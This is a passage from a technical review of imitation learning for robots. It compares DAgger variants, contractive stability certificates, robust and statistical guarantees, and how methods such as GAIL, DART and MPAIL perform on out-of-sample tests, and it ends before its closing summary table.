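A robot arm can usually pause while a person takes the controls, but a running robot may fall over. *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) therefore avoids switching control between the learner and the expert. At every step, the expert supplies an action, ten versions of the learner each propose one, and the robot executes a weighted compromise that favors the expert more when the learner's proposals are unreliable. CubeDAgger also trains the ensemble to keep the spread of its proposals within a set limit, and adds slowly varying noise to them so that the robot explores.

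Kobayashi tested the finished policies on three simulated robots by randomly disturbing their actions, which is closer to a push than most tests of DAgger are. CubeDAgger's policies withstood the disturbances better than EnsembleDAgger's. During data collection, the robots rarely performed worse than the expert did at its worst.

The physical test used a four-legged robot that scooped up three balls with a net. With EnsembleDAgger, the learner kept control early in the run. The human expert responded with exaggerated commands, and when control suddenly switched, the robot hit the walls. A version of CubeDAgger with rapidly changing noise shook the camera so much that the expert felt motion sick. Kobayashi stopped both after one trial. The full CubeDAgger completed three 30-minute trials, and the resulting policies scooped all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. Several failures occurred when the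 last ball was hidden behind the net.

### MoE-DAgger: a gate that knows the order of the task

Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-DAgger*, look for signs of uncertainty in the policy. Their robot arm pushes a cube along a shelf in five phases: approach, alignment, push, withdrawal and return. The policy has one group of outputs for each phase, and a component called the router sets the weight each group gets. (MoE stands for "mixture of experts", the usual name for this design, though these "experts" are parts of the learner.) The router's *entropy* is high when it spreads the weight widely across the groups.

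High entropy alone doesn't reliably indicate a problem. If the router divides its weight between approach and alignment, the robot is probably moving between these phases. The same division between approach and return has the same entropy, but it means the policy is confused. MoE-DAgger therefore ignores high entropy during a normal transition. It stops the robot and requests help if high entropy persists at any other time, if a transition takes longer than 1.5 seconds, or if the router goes back to an earlier phase.

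Heo and colleagues compared eight ways of training on a real robot arm. All except plain cloning received about the same extra time under human control, roughly 115 seconds for the lower-shelf task and 128 seconds for the upper-shelf task. The table gives success rates over 50 runs.

| Method | Lower shelf | Upper shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 52% | 48% |
| Cloning with extra full demonstrations | 58% | 46% |
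| Takeover at random moments, matched by phase | 62% | 60% |
| Gate on entropy, ignoring phases | 62% | 52% |
| Takeover by a human's decision | 72% | 68% |
| Gate on disagreement within an ensemble | 84% | 68% |
| Gate on disagreement between successive action chunks | 82% | 72% |
| MoE-DAgger | 84% | 78% |

About two minutes of well-timed corrections helped far more than the same time spent on full demonstrations. The evidence for this particular gate is weaker, because its lead over the gate on action chunks was only 2 and 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The gate on action chunks also needs no knowledge of the phases. Each method had only one set of corrections per task, so it is unknown how much the results would vary with a new set.

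Ignoring normal transitions seems to matter. Without that rule, success fell to 68% and 60%, and the robot collided in 10% and 16% of runs, compared with none for the full method. The drop in success could be due to chance, but the rise in collisions probably is not.

### What "safe" means in each method

Abyaneh and colleagues credit DAgger-style methods with "some level of safety assurance". The methods measure quite different things under that name.

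| Method | Who or what holds the gate | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | A coin toss | No definition |
| SafeDAgger | A network that predicts disagreement | Steering close to the expert's |
| DropoutDAgger | A test on repeated answers from one network | Reward during training as high as the expert's |
| EnsembleDAgger | Limits on disagreement and doubt | A familiar state and an action close to the expert's |
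| HG-DAgger | A person | Whatever the person judges to be safe |
| CubeDAgger | Nobody, since the actions are blended | No abrupt changes, and actions close to the expert's |
| MoE-DAgger | A rule on the router's history | No collision during the run |

None of these is a stability certificate, and Heo and colleagues state that their entropy measure is not a safety certificate. The assurance also applies mainly to data collection, because once the learner works alone, the gate has no expert to switch to. Zhang and Cho propose keeping the expert available after training, and Kelly and colleagues suggest switching to a more conservative controller when doubt is high. Safety after such a switch would depend on the conservative controller working from whatever state the learner had left the robot in.

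### Corrections compared with more demonstrations

DAgger learners train on more data than the cloned policies they start from, so a fair test has to give cloning an equal amount. *DreamVLA* (Park, Rasyad and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with a simulated humanoid. The learner was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning that also received the exact positions of objects.

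This version of DAgger collects new expert data only when the learner fails, instead of labeling every state. The simulator goes back to a random moment of the failed run, and the expert continues from there. Only successful recoveries enter the dataset. Training began with 200 expert demonstrations, and each of three rounds added 200 recoveries. The control learner received 800 ordinary demonstrations. The table gives each learner's success rate over 100 runs.

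| Task | 200 demonstrations | 800 demonstrations | 800 trajectories with DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0% | 0% | 54% | 89% |
| Open a drawer | 51% | 54% | 60% | 74% |
| Press a button | 59% | 57% | 69% | 81% |
| Walk, then pick up | 0% | 0% | 18% | 76% |

Quadrupling the number of demonstrations made almost no difference on any task, but corrections helped a lot where the learner had to grasp something, presumably because a hand that arrives slightly late or at the wrong angle is in a state no successful demonstration contains. The gap was 6 points on the drawer, which could be chance, and 12 on the button. If anything, the comparison favoured cloning, since a recovery starts partway through a run and so contains fewer steps than a full demonstration.

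The procedure depends on the simulator, because nobody can return a real humanoid to the exact state it was in two seconds before it dropped the bottle. The dataset also leaves out failed recoveries, so it contains nothing about states from which the expert cannot recover, which are the states that make $u$ large.

### When is a correction worth its price?

In many of these experiments the expert was a program, which doesn't get tired, but the work is considerable for a person. DAgger requires a label in every state. HG-DAgger requires fewer labels, but someone has to watch the whole time. The 115 and 128 seconds in the MoE-DAgger study include only the time at the controls, not the time spent waiting or marking the phases in the recordings.

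Theoretical results are mixed on whether this effort is worthwhile. Foster and colleagues proved that if the expert labels whole runs, and effort is measured by the number of runs, interactive methods cannot in general do better than cloning with the log-loss. They can do better in some cases, for example when the policy uses separate parameters at every step.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, changed the unit of cost to a single labelled state. Their version of DAgger runs the learner, picks one state at random from the run, asks for one label and updates the policy. Let $\mu$ be the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards, which is the counterpart of $u$. With $N$ labels and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the learner's shortfall is at most of order

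$$\frac{\mu\,T\,\log|\Pi|}{N}.$$

Suppose each of these labels costs as much as $C$ recorded steps of an ordinary demonstration. The same money then buys $CN/T$ full demonstrations, for which the bound on cloning is of order

$$\frac{R\,T\,\log|\Pi|}{C\,N},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward of a run. Interaction has the better bound if $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. Take a run of 1,000 steps that can earn 1 per step. If a mistake costs at most 10 before the expert has repaired it, a label can cost up to about 100 times as much as a demonstrated step. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, $\mu$ equals $R$ and interaction has no advantage in this comparison.

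Both bounds assume a deterministic expert that the learner can represent exactly. Li and Zhang also tested the method on four simulated robots. When both kinds of label cost the same, it did better than cloning, and on several robots it matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels. The benefit was smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper.

They also studied a hybrid that first uses demonstrations to rule out policies and then asks for labels. Its guarantee is never much worse than that of either source alone, and at some prices it did better than both on some of the robots. HG-DAgger, MoE-DAgger and DreamVLA follow a similar plan in practice. They start from a cloned policy and use the expert's time on its mistakes.

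$C$ covers only the expert. Li and Zhang's algorithm needs a new robot run for every label, so 1,000 labels take 1,000 runs under policies that are still being trained. Neither bound includes the robot's time or the damage it might do in those runs.

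## Policies with a proof of stability, and what the proof covers

GAIL, AIRL, VAIL, DART and DAgger can all produce policies that recover from a push, but none comes with a proof that a given policy will. Such a proof, called a *stability certificate*, shows that the robot's trajectories converge for a particular policy under stated assumptions. Abyaneh and colleagues built a policy with a stability certificate.

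### Reaching the target and keeping to the path

The classic certificate of stability is a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity $V(x)$ that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom. A robot whose $V$ always falls ends up at its target for much the same reason, a property called *asymptotic stability*. To guarantee this from every possible start, $V$ must also grow without limit far from the target.

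In the worked example, $x'=1.2x+u$, we can take $V=x^2$. With the policy $u=-kx$,

$$V(x')=(1.2-k)^2\,V(x),$$

so $V$ falls exactly when the gain $k$ lies between 0.2 and 2.2. The expert's gain of 0.7 passes. The cloned learner's gain of 0.15 fails, because $V$ then grows by about 10% per step, and an engineer could find this out without running the robot.

A Lyapunov function guarantees that a policy reaches its goal, but not which path it takes. For example, an expert might lift a cup over the rim of a box and lower it inside. A stable policy trained on this demonstration but started a few centimetres to one side may move the cup straight towards its final position and hit the box.

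Contraction is a condition on pairs of trajectories. A system contracts at rate $\gamma$ if any two of its trajectories, $y^a$ and $y^b$, satisfy

$$\|y^a(t)-y^b(t)\|\;\le\;\alpha\,e^{-\gamma t}\,\|y^a(0)-y^b(0)\|,$$

where the constant $\alpha\ge1$ allows the gap to widen at first. If one of the two is the trajectory from a demonstrated start, the robot approaches it from wherever it begins.

All the trajectories end in the same place, but the rate affects how much of the expert's path the robot follows. If the gap closes early, the robot follows most of the path, but if it closes slowly, the robot may arrive without ever having been on it. Abyaneh and colleagues used rates between 1 and 18.6, and in their error bound a run lasts one unit of time. With $\alpha=1$, a rate of 1 guarantees only that the gap shrinks to 37% of its initial size by the end of the run, while a rate of 18.6 guarantees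 that it shrinks to 1% in the first quarter.

Contraction also rules out some useful behaviour. If $\alpha$ is 2, two trajectories that start 1 cm apart can never be more than 2 cm apart, so they cannot pass on opposite sides of a post 10 cm wide. When the demonstrations differ, the policy converges to an average of them.

### A network that contracts whatever its parameters

Earlier methods mostly trained a policy under a contraction constraint, which is slow and tends to reduce accuracy. Abyaneh and colleagues' policy, SCDS (state-only contractive dynamical system), contracts for every setting of its parameters, even when it is badly trained. It can therefore be trained by ordinary gradient descent without a constraint.

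In the one-dimensional system $\dot z=-(\gamma+\theta^2)z$, where $\theta$ is the parameter to learn, the state decays at a rate of at least $\gamma$ for any $\theta$, because $\theta^2$ is never negative. SCDS uses a matrix version of this parameterization. Its core is a *recurrent equilibrium network*, which contracts if a certain matrix built from its weights is positive definite. The construction sets this matrix to $X^\top X+\epsilon I$, which is positive definite for any choice of $X$, and then derives the weights from it.

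This network updates a hidden state $z$, usually with 32 to 64 dimensions. A linear projection reduces $z$ to the dimensions of the robot's state, and a series of invertible layers then transforms the result into the planned motion. Each layer leaves half of its inputs unchanged and uses them to scale and shift the other half, so it is easy to invert. Invertible maps of this kind preserve contraction, so the proof still holds when the layers produce complicated curves.

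During training, the policy generates a whole trajectory from a demonstrated start, and the loss measures how far it strays from the expert's. The loss therefore includes the full effect of errors that build up over time. In the worked example, it would have immediately revealed the cloned learner's weak gain. Training needs only recorded states, without actions or velocities, but it takes longer than cloning. On two-dimensional data it took about 1,800 seconds, compared with 57 for cloning, although a discrete-time version took 382.

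### The bound for new starts

For a new start $\hat y_0$, Abyaneh and colleagues bound the mean squared error by

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lambda_m\,\ell(\hat y^m,y^m)\;+\;\frac{\alpha^2R^2}{HM}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-2\gamma}}{1-e^{-2\gamma/H}}.$$

The first term averages the policy's error $\ell$ over the $M$ demonstrated starts, with larger weights $\lambda_m$ for nearer ones. The second term covers the new start. $H$ is the number of steps, and $R$ is an upper bound on the sum of the distances from the new start to the demonstrated ones. For large $H$, the factor that depends on the contraction rate $\gamma$ is about 0.43 at $\gamma=1$ and 0.027 at $\gamma=18.6$, so faster contraction tightens the bound.

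The proof makes a small error by applying the triangle inequality to squared distances, for which it does not hold. If the policy's run is 1 away from the expert's and the new run is another 1 away in the same direction, the squared error is 4, but the proof's bound is only $1+1=2$. Doubling the bound fixes this. The reported values also depend on an estimate of $\alpha$ from random samples, which can miss the worst case, so they are estimates of a bound, not proven limits.

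### Results from new starts

The main tests used 30 handwriting motions, with seven demonstrations each, and robomimic's recordings of people operating robot arms. Abyaneh and colleagues compared SCDS with cloning and with two policies, SNDS and SDS-EF, that have a proof of asymptotic stability but not of contraction. SNDS learns a Lyapunov function along with the policy. SDS-EF uses an invertible map to transform a simple stable system into the required one. The table gives the mean squared error for two-dimensional handwriting and for the arm data, which consist of seven joint positions and seven joint velocities.

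| Policy | Handwriting, demonstrated starts | Handwriting, new starts | Arm, demonstrated starts | Arm, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.04 | 8.63 | 1.75 | 44.98 |
| SNDS | 0.02 | 2.73 | 2.42 | 6.88 |
| SDS-EF | 0.03 | 1.78 | 3.30 | 11.10 |
| SCDS | 0.02 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 2.68 |

Cloning did about as well as the other methods from the demonstrated starts, but some of its trajectories from new starts never reached the target. The new starts were within a tenth of the demonstrated start's distance from the origin, which is also the target for handwriting. When the radius increased to a quarter of that distance, the handwriting error was 0.57 for SCDS and 13.81 for cloning.

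SCDS differs from cloning in both its structure and its training, so either could explain the gap. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the contractive core with an ordinary recurrent network. Some trajectories from new starting points then diverged, which suggests that contraction matters. For this test, they gave plots for two tasks but no average errors.

The results only partly support the claim about rival methods. Cloning was the only policy tested without a guarantee, and GAIL, AIRL, VAIL, DART and DAgger were not included. The handwriting data come with no expert to query, so DAgger and DART could not have used them, but robomimic has a simulator in which GAIL could have trained a policy. The two baselines with a proof of stability also weaken the argument, because their handwriting errors were still about six and nine times that of SCDS.

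The measure is narrow because the arm can stay close to the expert's path and still fail the task. The arm's state does not include the position of the object it has to pick up, so if someone moves the object, a policy that takes only the joint state as input will still converge reliably to the object's old position.

### From the planned motion to the robot

SCDS outputs the states the robot should pass through, and the proof covers this plan. The robot also needs a low-level controller to turn the plan into motor commands, and the paper assumes one exists. This assumption is common and often reasonable for an arm moving freely at moderate speed. Abyaneh and colleagues deployed the policies on a simulated arm and a simulated wheeled robot, with 50 new starts each, and reported the distance from the expert's path but no success rates.

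In the worked example, suppose the plan is $x'=0.9x$, which contracts. A controller that knows the multiplier is 1.2 achieves this plan with $u=-0.3x$. Its gain of 0.3 lies between 0.2 and 2.2, so it also passes the Lyapunov test. But if the true multiplier is 1.5, the robot follows $x'=1.2x$ and the deviation grows by 20% per step, even though the proof about the plan is still correct. An engineer who knows only that the multiplier lies between 1.2 and 1.5 should require a gain between 0.5 and 2.2. The expert's gain also passes this stricter test. At a multiplier of 1.8, the value in the AIRL section, the expert is unstable, so a faithful copy of it cannot be certified.

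A push raises another difficulty. The hidden state has more dimensions than the robot's, so the measured position does not determine it. After a push, the software can either keep following the old plan or compute a new hidden state from the measured position. The proof covers a run from a single hidden starting state, and recomputing it at every step can destroy the contraction. Take a hidden system with

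$$\dot z_1=-z_1+4z_2,\qquad \dot z_2=-z_2,$$

and a planned position $y=z_1+z_2$. From one start, computed by SCDS's own rule, a deviation grows by about 21% and then dies out. If the software applies the same rule again every 0.1 units of time, the deviation grows by about 9% each time and never stops. This system is deliberately awkward, and nothing in the reported tests suggests that SCDS behaved this way. But an engineer who replans continually would need a further proof.

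### Stability as a constraint on training

Tu and colleagues certify the policy and the robot together, so they need to know the dynamics. They also give an example of what can go wrong without a stability constraint. The state doubles at each step in two directions, and the expert cancels the growth in both. Each of $m$ demonstrations starts in the second direction with probability $1/m$, so with 1,000 demonstrations there is a 37% chance that none does. A learner that does nothing in the second direction then fits the data perfectly, but when the robot starts there, its state doubles at every step. The constraint would exclude this learner, because its instability follows from the dynamics even though it does not appear in the data.

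Enforcing the constraint is hard because it must hold at every state in the region where the robot operates. On a linear system, Tu and colleagues found that the constraint made a difference only when data were scarce and the expert was nearly unstable, and even then the difference was small. They therefore left it out of their practical algorithm.

They also tested a softer version, which penalizes instability, on a ten-dimensional system with adjustable stability. The table gives the median distance between the learner's final state and the expert's.

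| Method | Most stable expert | Least stable expert |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.34 | 2.07 |
| Cloning with penalty | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| DAgger | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| DAgger with penalty | 0.20 | 0.99 |

This test includes DAgger, so it comes closer to the comparison needed to assess the claim about rival methods. Plain DAgger finished much nearer to the expert than cloning with the penalty when the expert was the least stable one, but cloning with the penalty finished nearer when the expert was the most stable. However, the penalty is not a proof of stability, and the test drew its starting points from the same distribution as training.

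### When the dynamics are uncertain

*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) combines two methods, one for the learner's own errors and one for changed dynamics. The first is TaSIL (Taylor series imitation learning), which trains the learner to match the slope of the expert's policy as well as its actions. In the worked example, an error of 0.55 in the gain hardly affects the actions near zero, but the slopes differ by 0.55 at every state, so training would correct the error. TaSIL needs the expert to supply its slopes, which is easy for a program but hard for a person.

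The second method, a form of *adaptive control*, runs while the robot operates. A model predicts the next state, and the controller treats the difference between the predicted and measured states as a disturbance to cancel. If the true multiplier is 1.5 and the model uses 1.2, the difference is $0.3x$. Cancelling it exactly would restore the behaviour the engineer certified, but the estimate lags and passes through a filter, so some error remains. Under suitable assumptions, the distance between the distributions of the real and intended states provably stays within some radius $\rho$.

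During training, the combined method requires the learner to match the expert under the worst distribution of states within this radius, and penalizes it for coming too near a forbidden region. With two boundaries and an allowed risk of 10%, for example, the required margin is about 4.5 times the radius.

In simulation, a drone learned to fly a circle from ten demonstrations and then faced unknown disturbances and a forbidden region. With TaSIL alone, the drone drifted off the circle. Adding the adaptive controller brought it closer to the circle, but only the full method also kept it out of the forbidden region. These flights were not certified, and Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose the radius by trial because computing it requires a policy that contracts under the assumed dynamics, and because the radius depends on the policy they were training.

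*Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that prepares a policy for changed dynamics using only expert recordings. It gives more weight to recorded steps that would become common under unfavourable dynamics, within a chosen limit, and trains the policy on the reweighted data. On three of four simulated walking robots, it withstood changes in gravity, joint stiffness or motor strength better than behaviour cloning and an earlier robust method.

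Reweighting cannot create a step that the recordings lack. If the multiplier in the worked example changes from 1.2 to 1.5, every state leads to a different next state, and no weighting of the old steps can reproduce the new ones. The method's guarantee is also limited to the states the expert would visit under the new dynamics, so it does not cover the learner's own drift. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail for changes beyond the chosen limit.

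### Cameras and contact

The policies above take positions, angles or velocities as input. If a policy took camera images instead, a proof of closed-loop stability would also need a model of how each movement changes the image.

Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, try to avoid this with a weaker property. They use the demonstration images to build a three-dimensional model of the scene and render what the camera would see from nearby positions. They then mark out the region where the target is visible and the view is familiar to the policy's image encoder. By Nagumo's theorem, a robot stays inside a region if its velocity never points outwards at the boundary. A recovery controller makes the smallest change to the policy's command that meets this condition.

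On a real Franka arm that sorted sweets, with unfamiliar starts and pushes during the run, the controller raised the success rate of one diffusion policy from 50% to 80% and of another from 50% to 82%. These are among the few results on real hardware for out-of-sample states of this kind.

The "execution guarantee" that Ahmed and colleagues derive is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees only the policy's best attainable success rate, which was about 85% on the real arm. Staying in the region does not imply reaching the goal, since a hand that hovers above the sweet forever also stays inside. The proof assumes that the policy succeeds wherever the target is visible and recognised, and the framework does not model whether a grasp will work. The printed formulas also contain two mistakes: every state satisfies the condition for belonging to the region, and the inequality for the recovery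 controller is reversed. The experiments presumably used corrected versions.

Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026) also use camera images and a real arm in *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, but they mean something different by contraction. A diffusion policy starts each action from random noise, and their training penalty encourages different noise to lead to similar actions. On the real arm, the penalty raised the success rate on several tasks, including one with a peg. However, the penalty does not stabilise the robot. In the worked example, a sampler that turned all noise into $u=-0.15x$ would contract perfectly, but the robot would still drift away.

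Contact also makes stability harder to prove because it changes the dynamics abruptly. *ContractionPPO* (2026) aims to certify a four-legged robot by training its policy together with a measure of distance under which trajectories contract. It uses reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

### Guarantees from test runs

Statistical guarantees need no model of the robot. Tu and colleagues list one kind, PAC-Bayes bounds, among the existing approaches to safe imitation learning. These bounds apply to a policy with randomly drawn parameters. Suppose each run costs between 0 and 1, and the engineer trains on $n$ randomly drawn environments. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

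$$\text{expected cost}\;\le\;\text{average training cost}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $P$ is a distribution over policies chosen before seeing the data and $Q$ is the one chosen afterwards. With 1,000 environments, a divergence of 10 and $\delta=0.01$, the expected cost is at most about 0.10 above the training average.

Conformal bounds work with a finished policy. Suppose engineers run it 99 times from random starts and record its largest distance from the expert's path in each run. A new run, drawn in the same way, has at least a 95% chance of staying within the 95th smallest of these distances.

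Either approach can cover starting states and pushes that the demonstrations lack, as long as the test conditions include them. The conformal bound applies to policies from GAIL or DAgger as well as to contractive ones. Simply counting successes can also give an out-of-sample guarantee without a stability proof. If a policy succeeds in all 300 of 300 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time under those conditions.

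These guarantees concern averages over new draws from the same distribution. They do not identify which starts will fail, and they can all hold even if a rare start sends the robot off course. If the robot has to carry a heavier load, the results of the 300 runs no longer apply and the engineers have to test it again.

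## The methods side by side on out-of-sample tests

Test runs can also show which method recovers best if every method gets the same task, the same expert and a comparable amount of data. Checking Abyaneh and colleagues' claim directly would require running GAIL, AIRL, VAIL, DART, DAgger and a contractive policy through the same out-of-sample tests. Several experiments make part of this comparison. GAIL, DAgger and DART appear in more than one of them, AIRL in one and VAIL in none.

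### States reached through the learner's own errors

Zhang and colleagues compared DAgger and DART with their own one-shot, fixed-noise procedure on the simulated HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Every method got the same number of expert runs, each up to 300 steps long, and DAgger and DART spread theirs over five rounds.

On HalfCheetah, fixed noise worked about as well as DAgger and DART once it was large enough. On Humanoid, it was more reliable than either. Zhang and colleagues say this is because DAgger collected its data with poor early learners, and a humanoid that falls over immediately visits few states worth labelling, while DART shaped its noise too aggressively. DAgger had matched DART on Humanoid when it retrained after every demonstration, so five rounds of retraining may be too few.

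Fixed noise also needed some tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried several levels on each robot and chose the highest level for Humanoid so that the recordings still contained 80% of the possible steps. On a real robot, an engineer would have to find that level by watching the expert fall. The result shows that a learner can overcome its own errors without repeated queries to the expert. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much the learner would gain from further rounds of interaction.

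#### Matching the expert's slopes

Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, introduced the slope-matching loss from the last section, which can also include higher derivatives. For a demonstration with states $x_t$, the loss of order $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{p+1}\sum_{j=0}^{p}\max_t\big\|\partial_x^{\,j}(\pi-\pi^*)(x_t)\big\|.$$

With $p=0$ this is behavioural cloning, scored by its largest action error, and with $p=1$ the learner must also match how the expert's action changes with the state.

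In the worked example, the cloned learner's slope error of 0.55 turns a deviation of $d$ into an action error of $0.55d$. The expert's loop can double that error to a deviation of $1.1d$, so the deviation can sustain itself. It no longer can once the slope error falls below 0.5. The gain is then above 0.2, which is exactly the threshold for the learner to be stable. If the regression also penalised the slope error at each of the 100 states, with the same weight as the action error, the gain would be within 0.00001 of 0.7.

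Pfrommer and colleagues generalise this argument. Let $\gamma(e)$ be the largest deviation that action errors of size $e$ can cause in the expert's closed loop. If $\gamma(e)$ shrinks faster than $e$ as $e$ approaches zero, matching the expert's actions is enough. If $\gamma(e)$ shrinks like $e^{1/r}$ with $r\ge1$, the learner must also match the expert's derivatives up to an order $p$ greater than $r-1$. Keeping the deviation below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ then takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-r}/\delta$ demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes smooth policies, a learner that can represent the expert, and initial states drawn from the same distribution as in training.

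The prediction was tested on a ten-dimensional system with $\gamma(e)=5e^{\nu}$ and adjustable $\nu$. According to the theory, cloning needs $\nu$ above 1, while using first derivatives lowers this limit to 1/2 and using second derivatives to 1/3. The learners' performance began to worsen near these values.

They then added first derivatives to cloning, DAgger and DART on simulated walking and running robots. With them, all three methods needed fewer demonstrations on the harder tasks, and cloning with derivatives nearly matched or beat ordinary DAgger and DART on every robot. On Swimmer, an easy task with a very robust expert, every method except ordinary DAgger came close to the expert at every budget. Ordinary DAgger again suffered from poor early rollouts.

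This comparison counts expert runs, which favors TaSIL because it gets more data from each run. The Humanoid's state has 376 numbers and its action has 17, so TaSIL receives up to 6,392 slopes for each recorded state in addition to the 17 actions. Pfrommer and colleagues also estimated the slopes by querying the expert at slightly shifted states. This worked about as well, but a person could hardly answer so many queries.

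#### A drone that flew well at first

*Constrained Imitation Learning for a Flapping Wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (K. C. and Lee, 2022) applied cloning, DAgger and DART to a simulated drone modelled on the monarch butterfly. The expert was an optimisation program that needed a few minutes to plan wing movements, while one flap takes about a tenth of a second. The learner was a small network that received the drone's position, orientation and velocities once per flap and set the wing movements for the whole flap.

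The cloned policy first brought the drone towards its hovering motion but let it drift away after more flaps, so a short test would not have revealed the failure. K. C. and Lee attribute the drift to inaccurate control close to the target, where small errors persist.

DAgger and DART can supply the missing data, but each new label takes minutes of computing. K. C. and Lee instead constrained the network to make no correction when the drone is exactly on its reference motion, and report that this stabilised the simulated drone without new expert data. The constraint removes only a constant offset in the correction. In the worked example, it would fix a learner that applied $u=-0.7x+0.01$, which would otherwise settle at 0.02 instead of zero. But the cloned learner, $u=-0.15x$, already satisfies the constraint and still drifts away from zero.

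Their version of DART began with undisturbed demonstrations because this improved the results, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that noisy demonstrations alone are not enough.

### New starting states

Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, tested learners from starting states far outside the demonstrations. A simulated car had to drive to a point 10 metres east and 10 metres north of the origin. The learners saw four demonstrations that began near the origin, and in training the car started within a square 1 metre wide. In the test, it started anywhere in a square 40 metres wide, facing in any direction.

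They compared GAIL with their own method, MPAIL, which also trains a discriminator but has no fixed policy. At each moment, MPAIL samples many sequences of actions and predicts where each would take the car. It scores them using the learned reward plus an estimate of the reward beyond the end of the plan, then acts on the best ones. In places the car has never been, MPAIL needs only the reward and the estimate of later reward to remain sensible, while GAIL needs a policy that still produces sensible actions.

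MPAIL reached the goal from many more starts than GAIL did, although it planned at most 3 metres ahead. Part of its advantage could have come from an approximate model of the car, which GAIL did not have, so Han and colleagues tested a version that learned the car's dynamics during practice. That version took longer routes from distant starts but still did better than GAIL and behavioural cloning. Many of the cars trained with GAIL or behavioural cloning failed even when they started close to the demonstrations, often just because they faced away from the goal.

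AIRL did not learn the task well enough to be included in the out-of-sample tests. The expert sometimes circled near the goal instead of stopping, so the discriminator rated circling as partly correct, and a learner that began circling the origin could get stuck there. This result is weak evidence about AIRL in general because it comes from a single task with an awkward expert.

MPAIL has no stability certificate, yet it recovered from starting states where GAIL failed, so the lack of a proof does not explain GAIL's failures in this experiment. MPAIL did better because it replanned at every step, using a reward that still made sense far from the data.

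### Disturbances and false readings

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, tested policies on four simulated walking and running robots while adding random noise to the robots' state. On a scale where the expert scores about 100, the cloned policy's score fell from 95 to 10 on Hopper and from 109 to 1 on Walker at the largest noise level. Their own method scored 62 and 49, but it had also trained on a large collection of imperfect runs that covered many more states than the expert's.

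The method keeps learning after deployment. When the robot has been in unfamiliar states for more than 20 steps, a discriminator scores its recent actions for similarity to the expert's, and the policy clones the higher-scoring ones. Yoon and Seo compared this with GAIL, which started from the same pretrained policy and discriminator. GAIL also improved with practice, but it improved less and its performance fluctuated more. A policy that simply cloned its own recent behaviour got worse.

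GAIL can therefore adapt to a disturbance if training continues, which is different from withstanding one with a fixed policy. The shared starting point makes the comparison of later updates fair, but it gave GAIL a better start than it normally has. The noise also left the robots' dynamics unchanged, so the experiment does not show whether either method could adapt to a heavier load.

Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, tested false inputs in a real car. Two networks trained by behavior cloning and one trained with a GAIL-style discriminator predicted the car's path over the next 20 steps at three intersections. An attack then changed each of the 97 input numbers by up to 0.05 in the direction that made the prediction worse. The table gives the average error at the end of the predicted path.

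| Policy | Normal inputs | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, simple network | 0.05 m | 6.4 m |
| Cloning, transformer | 0.06 m | 6.3 m |
| GAIL-style training | 0.05 m | 6.4 m |

Adversarial training gave no protection. The attack's size is hard to judge because the same limit of 0.05 applied to every input in its own unit. A 5-centimetre shift in another car's position is trivial, but a change of 0.05 per metre in lane curvature turns a straight road into a bend with a 20-metre radius.

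The experiment also leaves out most of what makes GAIL different. The learner trained only on recordings and its predictions never steered the car, so an error could not lead to a new state and then to a larger error. The results show that all three networks are sensitive to false inputs, but not how any of them would recover once off course.

### Changed dynamics

AIRL's transfer experiment remains the most direct test of changed dynamics, but only the AIRL policies were retrained in it. Han and colleagues added a test without retraining any policies. They recorded one lap by a small real car, trained each method in simulation and ran the resulting policies on the real car. The simulator never matches the car exactly, so the dynamics change on deployment.

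GAIL's car left the track or drove in circles. Its average distance from the demonstrated path was 0.56 metres, compared with 0.17 for MPAIL. When the researchers discarded GAIL's policy and gave its reward to a planner, the distance fell to 0.37 metres, so the reward contained useful information that the policy had not learned to use. These averages cover only the best five laps of each method and leave out its worst failures. GAIL had not converged reliably in simulation either, so the change of dynamics cannot fully explain its failures on the track.

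*Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) introduces Labyrinth, a benchmark of small mazes. Moving a wall changes where an action leads, but here the learner can see the new layout in an image. Each method was trained on 100 five-by-five mazes and tested on 100 new ones with the same start and goal.

| Method | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 37% | 2% |
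| DAgger | 57% | 4% |
| GAIL | 61% | 3% |
| Cloning, ten times longer training | 100% | 34% |
| Cloning, larger image network | 100% | 53% |

The first three methods solved between two and four new mazes each, which is too few to rank them. A better network made far more difference than the choice of method. DAgger's expert could label any state, but only in the training mazes, so its labels contained nothing about new layouts. GAIL normally interacts with the environment, but Gavenski and Rodrigues list it among the methods that do not, which makes its result harder to interpret. Mazes have discrete moves and no momentum, so they can test whether a policy can navigate a layout, but not whether small deviations of a robot arm die out.

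### What each method has shown

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. "Untested" means not tested in the studies discussed here, and other work may cover some of these cases.

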